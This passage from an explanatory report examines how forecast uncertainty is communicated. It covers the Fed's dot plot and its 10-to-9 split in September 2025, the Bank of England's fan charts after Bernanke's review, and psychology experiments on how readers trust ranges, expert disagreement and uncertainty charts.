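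With 5°C of warming, the 90th percentile for total sea-level rise is close to two metres. The number in the 2019 headlines was therefore about right for a planner with these costs, and the study recommended planning for rises above two metres. But the headlines misled readers who took that number for the expected rise.

Under the same rule, a planner who builds to the top of the IPCC's likely range assumes that U is about five times O, if the top of that range is an 83rd percentile. The ratio would be much higher for a hospital or a nuclear power station. At 19 to 1, the right figure is the 95th percentile, which is 178 cm for the ice sheets. The answers of a few experts also matter most at that percentile.

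Real costs rarely fit the rule's assumption that each extra centimetre costs the same. Flood damage, for example, can jump once water comes over a wall. The rule also assumes that the planner decides only once. If engineers can build foundations strong enough for the wall to be raised later, guessing too low costs less, and the planner can start with a lower percentile and wait for better evidence about Antarctica.

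## The Federal Reserve's dot plot and the Bank of England's fan chart

Central bankers are unusual forecasters because they set the interest rate they forecast and traders act on their numbers within minutes. To show uncertainty, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) publishes each official's own forecast in its dot plot, while the Bank of England publishes a single range of outcomes, agreed by a committee, in its fan chart. In 2024 a former Fed chair advised the Bank to give up the fan chart, and in 2026 a new Fed chair declined to take part in the dot plot.

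### What a dot stands for

Four times a year, up to 19 participants in the Fed's rate-setting meetings project growth, unemployment and inflation. Each also gives the interest rate they would consider appropriate at the end of this year and each of the next two or three years, and in the longer run. The Fed plots these rates as anonymous dots, one per person, in a chart called the dot plot.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that the dots are individual submissions, not committee decisions, which sometimes confuses the public. Each dot records what its author thinks the Fed should do, which may differ from what the author expects it to do. In The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), the St. Louis Fed similarly calls the projections "neither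 a committee plan nor a decision on future policy".

In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference* (2025), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said that each dot reflects what that participant thinks is the most likely scenario. The median dot is therefore a median of most likely values. An official who sees a serious risk of an inflation surge that would rule out rate cuts can submit the same dot as a colleague who sees no such risk.

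The press usually reports the median. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) also gives the full range and a "central tendency", which excludes the three highest and three lowest projections. The Federal Reserve's tables for September 2014 gave only the range and the central tendency, but by September 2020 they included a row for the median. Reporters could already find the median rate by counting dots, but the new row made it an official figure.

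### Ten dots against nine

On 17 September 2025 the Fed cut its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 4 to 4.25%. The dots use the middle of that range, 4.125%. The counts in Cooper (2025), in *Fed Review*, and in NAM's *Federal Reserve Cuts Interest Rate Target Amid Slowing Job Gains* show where the 19 participants wanted the rate at the end of 2025:

| Rate at end of 2025 | Further quarter-point cuts | Participants |
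|---|---|---|
| 4.375% | none, and no cut that day either | 1 |
| 4.125% | none | 6 |
| 3.875% | one | 2 |
| 3.625% | two | 9 |
| 2.875% | five | 1 |

The tenth of the 19 dots is at 3.625%, which the Fed rounds to 3.6%, so the headline was two more cuts. Nine participants wanted one more at most. The next table shows how small changes to the dots would have altered the median and the mean:

| Change | Median | Further cuts implied | Mean |
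|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.625% | two | 3.81% |
| One person moves from 3.625% to 3.875% | 3.875% | one | 3.82% |
| The lowest dot moves from 2.875% to 3.625% | 3.625% | two | 3.85% |
| The lowest dot is missing | 3.75% | one and a half | 3.86% |

If one person had changed their projection by a quarter of a point, the median would have moved by a quarter of a point and the mean by about a hundredth. With 18 dots, the Fed would have published the midpoint of the middle two, a rate nobody had projected.

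The lowest dot almost certainly came from Stephen Miran, a new governor and the only person to vote for a half-point cut that day. Cooper wondered whether the median would have shown only one more cut if Miran's predecessor, Adriana Kugler, had still been there. It would have if she had put the rate at 3.875% or higher, but nobody outside the Fed knows what she would have answered. Miran's dot mattered no more than the other nine on the same side, since a switch by any one of the ten would have changed the median.

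The June 2025 medians for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 had also depended on a 10–9 split among the dots. In September the 2026 median of 3.4% was slightly more secure, because 11 participants were at or below it.

The vote didn't reveal the split, since only Miran voted against the quarter-point cut. Only 12 of the 19 participants vote at any meeting, but all the dots count equally in the median. Because the dots are anonymous, an outsider can't calculate the median for the voters alone.

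### What reporters and traders made of the median

Fox Business' *What is the Fed's outlook for interest rate cuts, inflation and jobs* reported that the dot plot "shows two more interest rate cuts this year", one in October and one in December. It also gave the range of the dots, 2.9% to 4.4%. The dots describe only the end of the year, so a single half-point cut would have fitted them equally well. CFO Dive wrote that officials, in a median projection, estimated that they "will reduce" the rate to 3.6%. None of the 19 officials had been asked what the committee would do, and nine had given a higher figure.

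The Fed did cut twice more that year, matching the median, but readers who took the median as a forecast were misled about how firmly the committee held it. Powell said at the press conference that it was "not incredibly obvious what to do".

The full range was a useful addition, but it depended on only two people's forecasts. The central tendency ran from 3.6% to 4.1%, so it covered both two more cuts and no more cuts. A count would have been clearer still: "Ten of 19 Fed officials favour at least two more cuts this year, and nine favour one at most." The Fed's own September 2014 projections included a bar chart showing how many participants thought the first rate rise should come in each year, with one choosing 2014, 14 choosing 2015 and two choosing 2016.

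Traders took the new median less literally than reporters did. investingLive's *Sept Federal Reserve forecasts* (2025) listed an expected median of 3.875% for the end of 2025, so the published figure was a quarter-point surprise. According to Cooper, market prices implied 0.43 points of further cuts by December before the announcement, 0.475 after it, and 0.45 after Powell spoke. The surprise in the median was more than five times the largest change in market pricing.

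This is weak evidence about the median's influence, because it comes from a single afternoon and the Fed released its decision, a reworded statement and all its projections together. Traders had also already expected nearly two more cuts, so the new median mostly matched their expectations. Bernanke reports that in Norway, Sweden and New Zealand, where the central banks publish an official forecast of their own rate, the forecast clearly influences market expectations. Staff there told him that market participants treat it as a forecast, not a promise, and sometimes disagree with it.

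### What the dots leave out

Sahm (2026) reports in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* that the Fed held its rate at 3.75 to 4% in October 2026. Two committee members voted for a higher rate. Thirteen months earlier, the 19 dots officials drew for the end of 2026 had a median of 3.4%, and the highest was 3.875%, the midpoint of the October range.

The dots show only how much officials' projections differ, not how uncertain each official is. Anyone who read the scatter of dots as the range of likely outcomes would have thought such a rate barely possible.

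The Fed does publish other charts that address this. One type puts a band around the median, but the band's width depends only on the errors of past forecasts, so it is the same whether the dots coincide or scatter. Another shows how many participants think that uncertainty is unusually high, or that the risks lean in one direction. Bernanke notes that these answers do not amount to a distribution of outcomes. The bands get little attention. Cooper's review, written for traders, goes through the dots year by year and discusses the medians and the central tendency, but it doesn't mention the bands.

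The medians for different variables can also seem inconsistent with each other. The September 2025 medians had higher growth and inflation in 2026 than the June medians, but lower interest rates. Cooper expected Powell to have to explain why the Fed was cutting rates in such an economy. But the middle official can differ from one variable to the next, as in the AI surveys, so the medians together may not match any one official's view of the economy.

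### How the Bank of England draws a fan

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, and its published forecast represents their "best collective judgement", a phrase the Bank has never defined. Since the 1990s the Bank has drawn this forecast as a fan chart. A central band shows the most likely path for inflation, growth or unemployment over three years, and paler bands on both sides widen over the forecast period. The committee expects the result to fall in the central band about 30% of the time and somewhere inside the fan 90% of the time.

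According to Bernanke, at the time of his review Bank staff began with the Bank's forecast errors since 2004 to set the shape of the fan, giving less weight to those of 2020. The committee could then widen or narrow the fan, which it rarely did, or skew it upwards or downwards, which it did more often.

A skewed fan separates the most likely value from the median and the mean. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%. Below it, outcomes follow half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and above it, half of a wider curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two halves meet at the peak. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or two in three. The mean is

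**mean = most likely value + 0.8 × (standard deviation above − standard deviation below)**

which gives 2.8%, and the median is about 2.6%. A journalist who reports the middle of this fan as "the Bank's forecast" is quoting a figure that the Bank itself expects inflation to exceed.

The fan also inherits any fault in the assumptions behind its central path. The Bank's forecast assumes that interest rates will follow market prices and that the government will do only what it has announced. In August 2022 this meant assuming, contrary to general expectation, that ministers would do nothing to reduce household energy bills, and the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession. In November 2022 the market path for interest rates was probably higher than the committee itself expected, and the Bank again forecast a long recession. Bernanke also points out that market prices, ignoring risk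 premiums, reflect the average of what traders think possible, but the Bank used them in a forecast of the most likely outcome.

### Bernanke's case against the fan

After inflation had far exceeded its forecasts, the Bank asked Bernanke to review its methods. His report, published in April 2024, advised the Bank to stop publishing fan charts, for these reasons:

- The committee's changes to the width and skew had little or no basis in data or quantitative analysis, so the chart gave a false sense of precision.
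- Past errors are a defensible starting point, but they take no account of changes in the economy or in the way the Bank forecasts.
- The Bank drew the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a greater risk of high inflation should alter the other two. Drawing them consistently would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.
- The public paid the charts little attention, and news reports rarely showed them. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought that they communicated little.

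He proposed replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty, containing a chart of past forecast errors, an analysis of recent mistakes, a written description of the main risks, and scenarios showing how the economy might develop under other assumptions. His proposal would also drop the mean forecasts, because the Bank calculated them from the skew.

His first objection is strong, but it applies to the committee's adjustments, not to the chart. A fan drawn from past errors alone would avoid the objection and contain the same information as the chart of errors he wants to keep. The European Central Bank's staff already publish symmetrical fans drawn this way.

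The argument about attention is weaker. If journalists ignore a fan chart on the Bank's main forecast, they are unlikely to reproduce a chart of old errors from a section on risk. His evidence also comes from interviews, which show what professionals think of the chart but not what ordinary readers learn from it.

Replacing numbers with words also has a drawback, because "risks to the upside" could describe a 51% or a 90% chance that inflation will exceed the forecast. A committee that publishes a made-up skew has at least given a number that outsiders can check later. Scenarios can show why the forecast might be wrong, which a fan chart can't, but they have no probabilities unless someone assigns them, as readers of *AI 2027* found.

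### What the Bank has done since

The Bank said on the day Bernanke's review was published that it would accept all 12 of his recommendations and phase in the main reforms, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. Eighteen months later, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the fan charts would stay "for now", in a simpler form based on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words and stop adjusting the shape of the fan. Staff would continue to study how best to communicate uncertainty to different audiences.

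Since November 2025, the Bank has also given each committee member space in the minutes to explain their own view. Previously, the minutes named the members who had voted against a decision but did not attribute arguments to anyone. The Bank now describes its central projection as one that a majority of the committee considers a reasonable baseline, which is more modest than "best collective judgement".

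| | Fed's dots | Bank's fan before the change | Bank's fan and minutes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between officials | visible, without names | not in the chart | in words, with names |
| Range of possible outcomes | only in separate charts | visible | visible, from past errors alone |
| Risks greater on one side | a count of officials, in a separate chart | visible as a skew | in words |

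The single headline number is still in use. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, opens with a summary that forecasts inflation rising from 3.5% to "around 5%" by the middle of 2027, without giving a range. The overview then explains that the speed of the later fall is uncertain and depends on energy prices, wages and demand. This helps a careful reader, but a hurried one will remember only the 5% figure.

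### The Fed's review of its own forecasts

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair, left his dot out of the June 2026 projections. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that 18 officials submitted dots. Pierson (2026), in *Fed launches task forces on data, jobs and inflation*, reported that the Fed set up five task forces in July, including one on communications. Warsh had reviewed the Bank of England's communications in 2014, and on his advice the Bank began to publish its minutes on the day of each decision.

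The journalist Liz Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth and thinks Warsh is probably right about it. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, agrees that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts" and that some of their decisions had become predetermined, but calls Warsh's way of changing this a masterclass in poor management. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, finds the new communications confusing and advises readers to ignore Warsh's press conferences and follow John Williams, the head of the New York Fed, for the committee's view. The Federal Reserve (2026) still published new projections after its meeting of 15–16 September.

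Mahedy's complaint is a good reason to change how officials treat their forecasts, because an official who sees a dot as a commitment will hesitate to abandon it when the economy changes. But abolishing the dot plot would remove the one chart that showed the ten-to-nine split, and reporters would probably look for a headline number elsewhere, as Sahm already does by following one official. Dropping only the median would be a smaller change, but anyone could still calculate it from the dots, and publishing the count beside the median would do more good.

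Bernanke raised the possibility that members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee might one day each project the Bank's own interest rate, under their own names, with the median feeding into the forecast. He made no formal recommendation, partly because that median might not represent the committee's collective view. On a committee of nine, the median is the fifth-highest answer, so the problem of September 2025 could arise whenever the members split five to four.

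Neither bank asks its officials for the information needed to show both how much they disagree and how unsure each of them is. The Fed could ask each participant for a low, a middle and a high value, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panellists, and draw 19 short lines in place of 19 dots. The lines would show both, and a pooled distribution could then replace the median in the summary table. This would be more work for the officials, and the ranges would be only as good as their judgment. But each official would be responsible for one range and could compare it with what happened, whereas no single member of the Bank's committee was responsible for the skew of the old fan.

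## Experiments on how readers take ranges and expert disagreement

Bernanke's view that the public learns little from a fan chart rested mainly on interviews with professionals. Psychologists have tested ordinary readers by giving randomly chosen groups the same estimate with or without its uncertainty. Many of these experiments examine a common worry among officials and scientists, that people will trust experts less if the experts admit they are unsure. On average, a numeric range reduces trust only slightly. Disagreement among experts reduces it more, but a panel whose forecasts lie decades apart can't honestly leave that disagreement out.

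### Numeric ranges and vague words

The most thorough tests are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In one of the online experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 was not statistically significant.

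The team then pooled the four online experiments. The table gives the effects as d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings:

| | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.15 means that a random reader who saw the range has a 54% chance of trusting the number less than a random reader who didn't. If the range had no effect, the chance would be 50%. For a reader who saw the vague sentence, the chance is 65%.

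Small changes in wording also mattered. About 1,200 people read a news-style report that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000, in one of eight versions. These are five of them, compared with the bare figure:

| Wording | Trust in the number |
|---|---|
| "an estimated 116,000" | no significant change |
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | no significant change |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | lower (d about 0.36) |
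| "116,000 (±99,000)" | lower (d about 0.36) |
| 116,000, with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower | lower (d about 0.36) |

The word "estimated" preserved trust only because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty. A journalist who writes "an estimated 2047" therefore tells readers almost nothing about how uncertain the forecast is.

The range reduced readers' trust when it appeared alone but not when it appeared beside the central figure. This is relevant to proposals to replace the median with a range, as Ord advised and as CDC did for COVID-19 cases. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one experiment and the team did not report a direct test of one wording against the other, but it favours keeping the median and putting the range next to it.

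On the BBC's site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the same with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" in brackets. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) and did not change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and one version added a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. The effects were similar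 in nearly every country, though the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

### Whether readers take the range in

In May 2020, Kerr and colleagues also tested a real forecast, telling some of 2,309 British adults to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week and giving others the current figure. Adding a range again did not significantly reduce trust. But readers rated the forecast no more uncertain with its range of 371 to 1,081 than without it (3.94 against 3.99 on the seven-point scale), although the top of the range was nearly three times the bottom.

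Some ranges may be harmless because readers take little notice of them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. They suggest that people may be unable to tell a wide range from a narrow one without some context. Their analysis of another experiment suggested that stating uncertainty lowers trust in a number by making the number seem more uncertain, which they point out is a sensible reaction. A forecaster who conveys how uncertain a date is should expect people to rely on it somewhat less.

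The averages also hide opposite reactions to ranges. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants across several studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may also respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

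### Experts in conflict

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 articles and book chapters reporting 68 experiments on 38,947 people. They sorted the messages by kind of uncertainty: a gap in knowledge, a numeric range or probability, a reminder that science can always change, or disagreement among experts or studies.

Most of the negative effects came from disagreement among experts. Of the 29 publications that tested it, 17 found that it lowered belief in the message, the credibility of its source, readers' sense of certainty or their willingness to act. Gustafson and Rice write that no publication found a positive effect of disagreement, or a negative effect of ranges and probabilities. But their table includes a 2006 study in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge, and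 a 1995 study in which ranges made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert. The overall pattern is still clear, although many of the samples were small and consisted of students.

In ten of the 17 publications, readers came away thinking that scientists were less certain, but this is not always a harm. Five of the ten concerned vaccines or climate change, where a message that plays up disagreement can leave readers with a false picture of what scientists think. When a panel's dates for AGI differ by decades, readers who conclude that the experts are unsure have understood the report. Only four of the 17 reported that the source lost credibility.

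Gustafson and Rice cite work by Smithson (1999) suggesting that people prefer ambiguity to conflict. Psychologists in New York tested this preference by giving 130 students three pairs of forecasts for sea-level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. Each pair covered the same span, from 10 to 40 inches:

| | One scientist | The other scientist | Students' average best guess | Width of the range they thought likely | Confidence (1 to 7) |
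|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared range | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 | 25.9 | 23.3 | 4.28 |
| Rival numbers | 10 | 40 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 3.78 |
| Rival ranges | 10 to 25 | 25 to 40 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 3.98 |

The students rated the shared range as the most credible and most likely to be accurate, and the rival numbers as the least. They paid no attention to whether the scientists had used the same climate model or different ones.

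A larger experiment, with 937 people drawn mostly from an American online panel, gave the same order of preference, but the gap in confidence between the shared range and the rival numbers shrank from 0.5 points to 0.16. People still disliked conflicting forecasts, but their spending on insurance against a wrong guess no longer differed significantly.

Students who saw estimates of 10 and 40 from two scientists guessed 25, which neither had given. Readers average conflicting forecasts, much as a panel's organisers do when they publish a median. When the experts split into two groups, readers and organisers can both make the mistake of settling on a middle figure that few or no experts support.

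The central difficulty in reporting a wide spread is that organisers who want readers' trust have a reason to choose the less accurate description. The experts in the invented Panel 3, for example, fall into two camps. The organisers could write "between 2030 and 2075", which readers would probably find credible although no expert's date falls near the middle. Or they could report that the experts are split, which is more accurate but which readers will like less.

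The experiment with 937 people, which included 30 pairs of ranges, suggests a partial solution. People rated pairs that overlapped, or in which one range lay inside the other, much like a shared range. They rated pairs that only touched, or that had a gap between them, like open conflict. Experts who are individually unsure will often give overlapping ranges even when their medians are far apart. Publishing each expert's range would therefore show the disagreement and probably reduce trust less than a list of single dates would. If the ranges don't overlap, readers ought to see a conflict. Nobody in these experiments saw more than two experts at once, so we can only guess at the effect of a whole panel's ranges.

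### A best case, a worst case and storm surge

*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues gave each of 1,174 American adults, a nationally representative sample, one of three messages. The first predicted only that global warming would raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. The second added a worst case, and the third added both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet. The share of readers with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those given both cases than among those given only the single figure. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account of the study by one of the researchers, adds that readers given both cases also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

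Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the gain disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single figure. Education and party made no difference to the results.

Howe concludes that scientists might do better to stress uncertainty with predictable bounds than uncertainty nobody can quantify. This fits the findings on vague sentences, but the evidence is weaker than the two percentages make it look. If the six combinations of messages had equal numbers of readers, each had about 196. The standard error of a difference between two such groups is 4 or 5 points, unless very few or nearly all readers reported high trust. Chance could easily produce a 4.9-point drop, and Gustafson and Rice list the message with storm surge as having no significant effect. They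 list the gain from the best and worst cases as significant, but it is at most about twice the standard error.

The storm-surge message also described a new danger, sea water reaching farther inland, so readers may have been reacting to that danger rather than to its unpredictability.

### What readers imagine inside a range

A range of 62 to 238 cm doesn't tell readers which values in it are likely. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) ran three studies on what people assume about this and found substantial variation. Some people assume the middle values are most likely, while others assume every value is equally likely. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the more numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that all values were about equally likely.

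For 5°C of warming, the pooled sea-level forecast has a median of 111 cm and a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm. A reader who assumes the 90% is spread evenly across that range will put the median at 150 cm and the chance of more than two metres at about 24%, while the published percentiles imply 10% to 12%. Printing the median beside the range would show readers that more of the probability lies in the lower half.

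Readers also narrow the ranges they are given. In the experiment with 937 people, when two scientists agreed on a range of 10 to 40 inches, the average reader thought 14 to 31 inches was likely. Readers lowered the top of the range, which matters more for a sea wall, by about 9 inches and raised the bottom by about 4.

Political views also affect how readers interpret a range. *Seeing what you want to see* reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews shaped how they imagined values were distributed within an ambiguous range. Gustafson and Rice, who cite the work, say that the topics were climate change and gun control. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and intelligence, but it weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. A short explanation, such as "values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends", may therefore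 be worth including if it is true of the forecast.

Probability words are even more open to interpretation. According to van der Bles and colleagues, a large body of research shows that people differ considerably in what they understand by "likely" and "unlikely".

People also read a margin of error into a single number. Someone who hears a forecast high of 67°F expects the real temperature to fall in a range around it, according to the account of Howe's experiment. Kerr and colleagues found that readers considered a single figure for next week's deaths more uncertain than a single figure for the current week (3.99 against 3.72). Both findings fit Ord's claim that people who hear "four years" allow for a margin. But people know from daily experience how far weather forecasts can miss, and they have no such experience with AGI forecasts, so their margin for "2047" is probably much too narrow,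 though none of these experiments measured it.

### Readers who already hold a view

An average effect can also be near zero because two large effects cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this in two American experiments on present evidence, reported in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025). In one, 601 people read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. In the other, 1,001 people read either that hurricanes had become more frequent since 1900 or that they had not. Half of each group also read, in words, that the evidence was uncertain and why.

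On average, admitting uncertainty barely changed people's trust in the information. When the message didn't admit uncertainty, people trusted evidence that suited their existing beliefs far more than evidence that didn't. In the hurricane experiment, admitting uncertainty reduced the standardised strength of this link between belief and trust from 0.50 to about 0.10. It raised trust among people who doubted the message and lowered trust among those who already agreed with it. The pattern held for people on both sides of the hurricane question.

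Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar effect with immigration figures and found none. Dries and colleagues suggest that those messages may not have been controversial enough. Dries and colleagues used verbal caveats in their own experiments, so the effect could be weaker with numeric ranges. If it does extend to forecasts, a report that stresses how unsure AI researchers are would gain some trust among people who think AGI is far off and lose some among those who expect it soon, and the average trust across all readers would not show either change.

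### When the forecast turns out too optimistic

All of these experiments measured readers' immediate reactions, but forecasters also have to face their readers later. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested that situation in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, using a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine and a sample of 2,165 British adults in December 2020.

Participants read an estimate of either the vaccine's effectiveness or its safety. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a confidence interval, and some also read why the estimate could not be more exact. After answering questions about themselves, they read an update in which the real result was at the bad end of the interval. The rate of serious side effects, for example, rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

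Before the update, the interval did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. Its only significant negative effect was that perceived safety was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale when the team added an explanation. After the update, which was bad news, willingness fell by an average of 0.14 points over the whole sample. Among people who had read about effectiveness, those who had seen an interval were significantly more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the single figure. The result for safety was similar but not quite significant. People who had seen an interval were also more likely to say that the update was as they had expected.

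Ratings of the vaccine's safety and effectiveness were mostly no higher with an interval than without one. The update also came within the same survey, and the experiment guaranteed that the outcome would fall inside the interval, which real forecasters can't do, as CDC found with its case forecasts. The experiment suggests that if *AI 2027* had prominently stated its authors' medians and ranges in April 2025, their later dates would have looked less like a retreat.

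### How far this applies to forecasts decades apart

Most of the evidence concerns present facts, such as last quarter's unemployment. The studies closest to long-range forecasting include two publications on climate projections by Joslyn and colleagues, listed in Gustafson and Rice's table, with 2,732 participants in total. Ranges or probabilities increased trust in both. In one publication, trust rose more among Republicans than Democrats, and in one experiment from the other, it rose only among people who doubted climate change.

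The width of the ranges is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least for dates:

| What the range described | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment rate, in the BBC test | 3.7% to 4.1% | 1.1 |
| COVID-19 deaths a day next week | 371 to 1,081 | 2.9 |
| Sea-level rise over 100 years | 1 to 7 feet | 7 |
| Fall in UK unemployment | 17,000 to 215,000 | 13 |
| Years until automation of all occupations is 50% likely (middle 70% of AI researchers) | 20 to 200 | 10 |
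| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (5th to 95th percentile of tournament forecasts above zero) | 0.0001% to 37% | almost 400,000 |

Readers have accepted ranges that are proportionally about as wide as the AI researchers' range of dates. None of these studies tested a range nearly as wide as the one for extinction. One study in Gustafson and Rice's table, on the side effects of medicines, found that only the widest range it tested significantly affected credibility and perceived risk.

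The source of the range is a larger obstacle. The ranges that did not reduce trust in the experiments came from a single official report, model or group of scientists, and readers could take them as a measured margin of error. The rows for AI show how far people differ, which is the kind of uncertainty that accounted for most of the harmful effects in Gustafson and Rice's review. Presenting that disagreement in the style of a margin of error would rely on trust that readers give to measured ranges.

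It is also less clear whether readers act sensibly on a range than whether they trust it. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite one study in which a range for the probability of extreme weather made people less willing to take environmental action, and another in which weather forecasts that included uncertainty led people to take more appropriate precautions.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers would make a good test. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups of readers different versions of the result: 2047 alone, 2047 with the range that holds the middle half of the answers, both 2047 and 2116 with the question behind each, or a few experts' own ranges side by side. They could then ask each reader how likely the event is by 2035, whether the experts agree, and how much the reader trusts the result. Checking the first two answers against the survey would show whether a wording that readers trust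 somewhat less leaves them better informed.

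## Experiments on charts of uncertain forecasts

Most of the experiments on trust state the range in a sentence. Other researchers have randomly assigned readers to different charts of the same forecast and compared what each group understood. Readers trust a band around a central line most, but they tend to imagine details inside it that the band doesn't show. Drawing a line for each forecaster shows disagreement more accurately, though readers misread those lines in other ways.

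### A line and a shaded band

The most common kind of chart shows time along the bottom and the median or mean forecast as a line, surrounded by a shaded band that widens towards the right. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found 48 COVID-19 forecast charts that showed uncertainty. Of these, 29 used intervals such as bands, 14 compared several models or scenarios, and 5 explained the uncertainty in text.

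Readers need to know what share of outcomes a band should contain, but they make little use of that number. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed 800 Americans the same band around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths, labelled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. The average trust ratings, out of 100, were 51, 53, 70 and 67. No rating is correct, because a forecaster can be honest about a 25% interval. But in a bell-shaped forecast, the 95% interval is about six times as wide as the 25% interval, so the same band implies about six times as much uncertainty when it is labelled 25% than when it is labelled 95%.

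A 95% band can show the margin of error of an average, as in the AI Impacts chart, or the range in which 95% of outcomes should fall. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment in which margin-of-error bands misled readers more than outcome ranges did. This result supports Adamczewski's decision to drop the thin margin-of-error band from the AI survey's chart.

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested how readers think forecasts are distributed within a band. They arranged 22 temperature forecasts up to 2099 in four ways: evenly spread, bell-shaped, in two clusters, and as they were in 22 real climate models. Each of 440 Americans saw one arrangement, drawn as a band, 22 separate lines or nine lines, and chose the shape they thought matched it from a set of pictures. When the forecasts were not bell-shaped, people who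 saw a 95% band with a darker 50% band inside it chose the bell more often than people who saw lines.

A band doesn't show whether forecasts cluster, so readers who saw bands had to guess the shape. The test also favoured the lines somewhat, because the answer choices were drawn as lines too. Even when the forecasts were bell-shaped, people who saw lines recognised the bell more often than people who saw bands.

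Zou and colleagues then marked two high temperatures and asked which was the realistic upper limit. One was at or above the highest forecast and the other slightly below it. People who saw lines chose the higher temperature far more often than people who saw bands. Both groups seem to have treated the top line or the top of the band as the limit of what could happen, although a 95% band is meant to leave out one outcome in twenty.

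### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center maps a storm's forecast as a cone that starts at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path. The cone shows where the storm's centre may go, and according to *The Imperial College Storm Model (IRIS) Dataset* it contains the observed track in two thirds of cases. Even when the centre stays inside the cone, wind and rain can reach far outside it.

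*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* found that people can misread the width of a storm's forecast cone as the size of the storm, and so think a storm will grow when its path is hard to predict. People who instead saw possible tracks drawn as separate lines had a better sense of where the storm was likely to go. But when they judged the danger at one place, they could give too much weight to a single line.

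Even researchers can misdescribe the cone. The same article wrongly gives places inside the boundary a 66% chance of being struck by the storm's centre. Two towns on opposite edges of the cone can't each have a 66% chance, because the centre will pass over at most one of them.

In August 2024 the Center began issuing an experimental cone that also colours the inland areas under storm watches and warnings. The colours show people where to expect danger, which the cone alone does not, but the edge of the cone still means what it did before.

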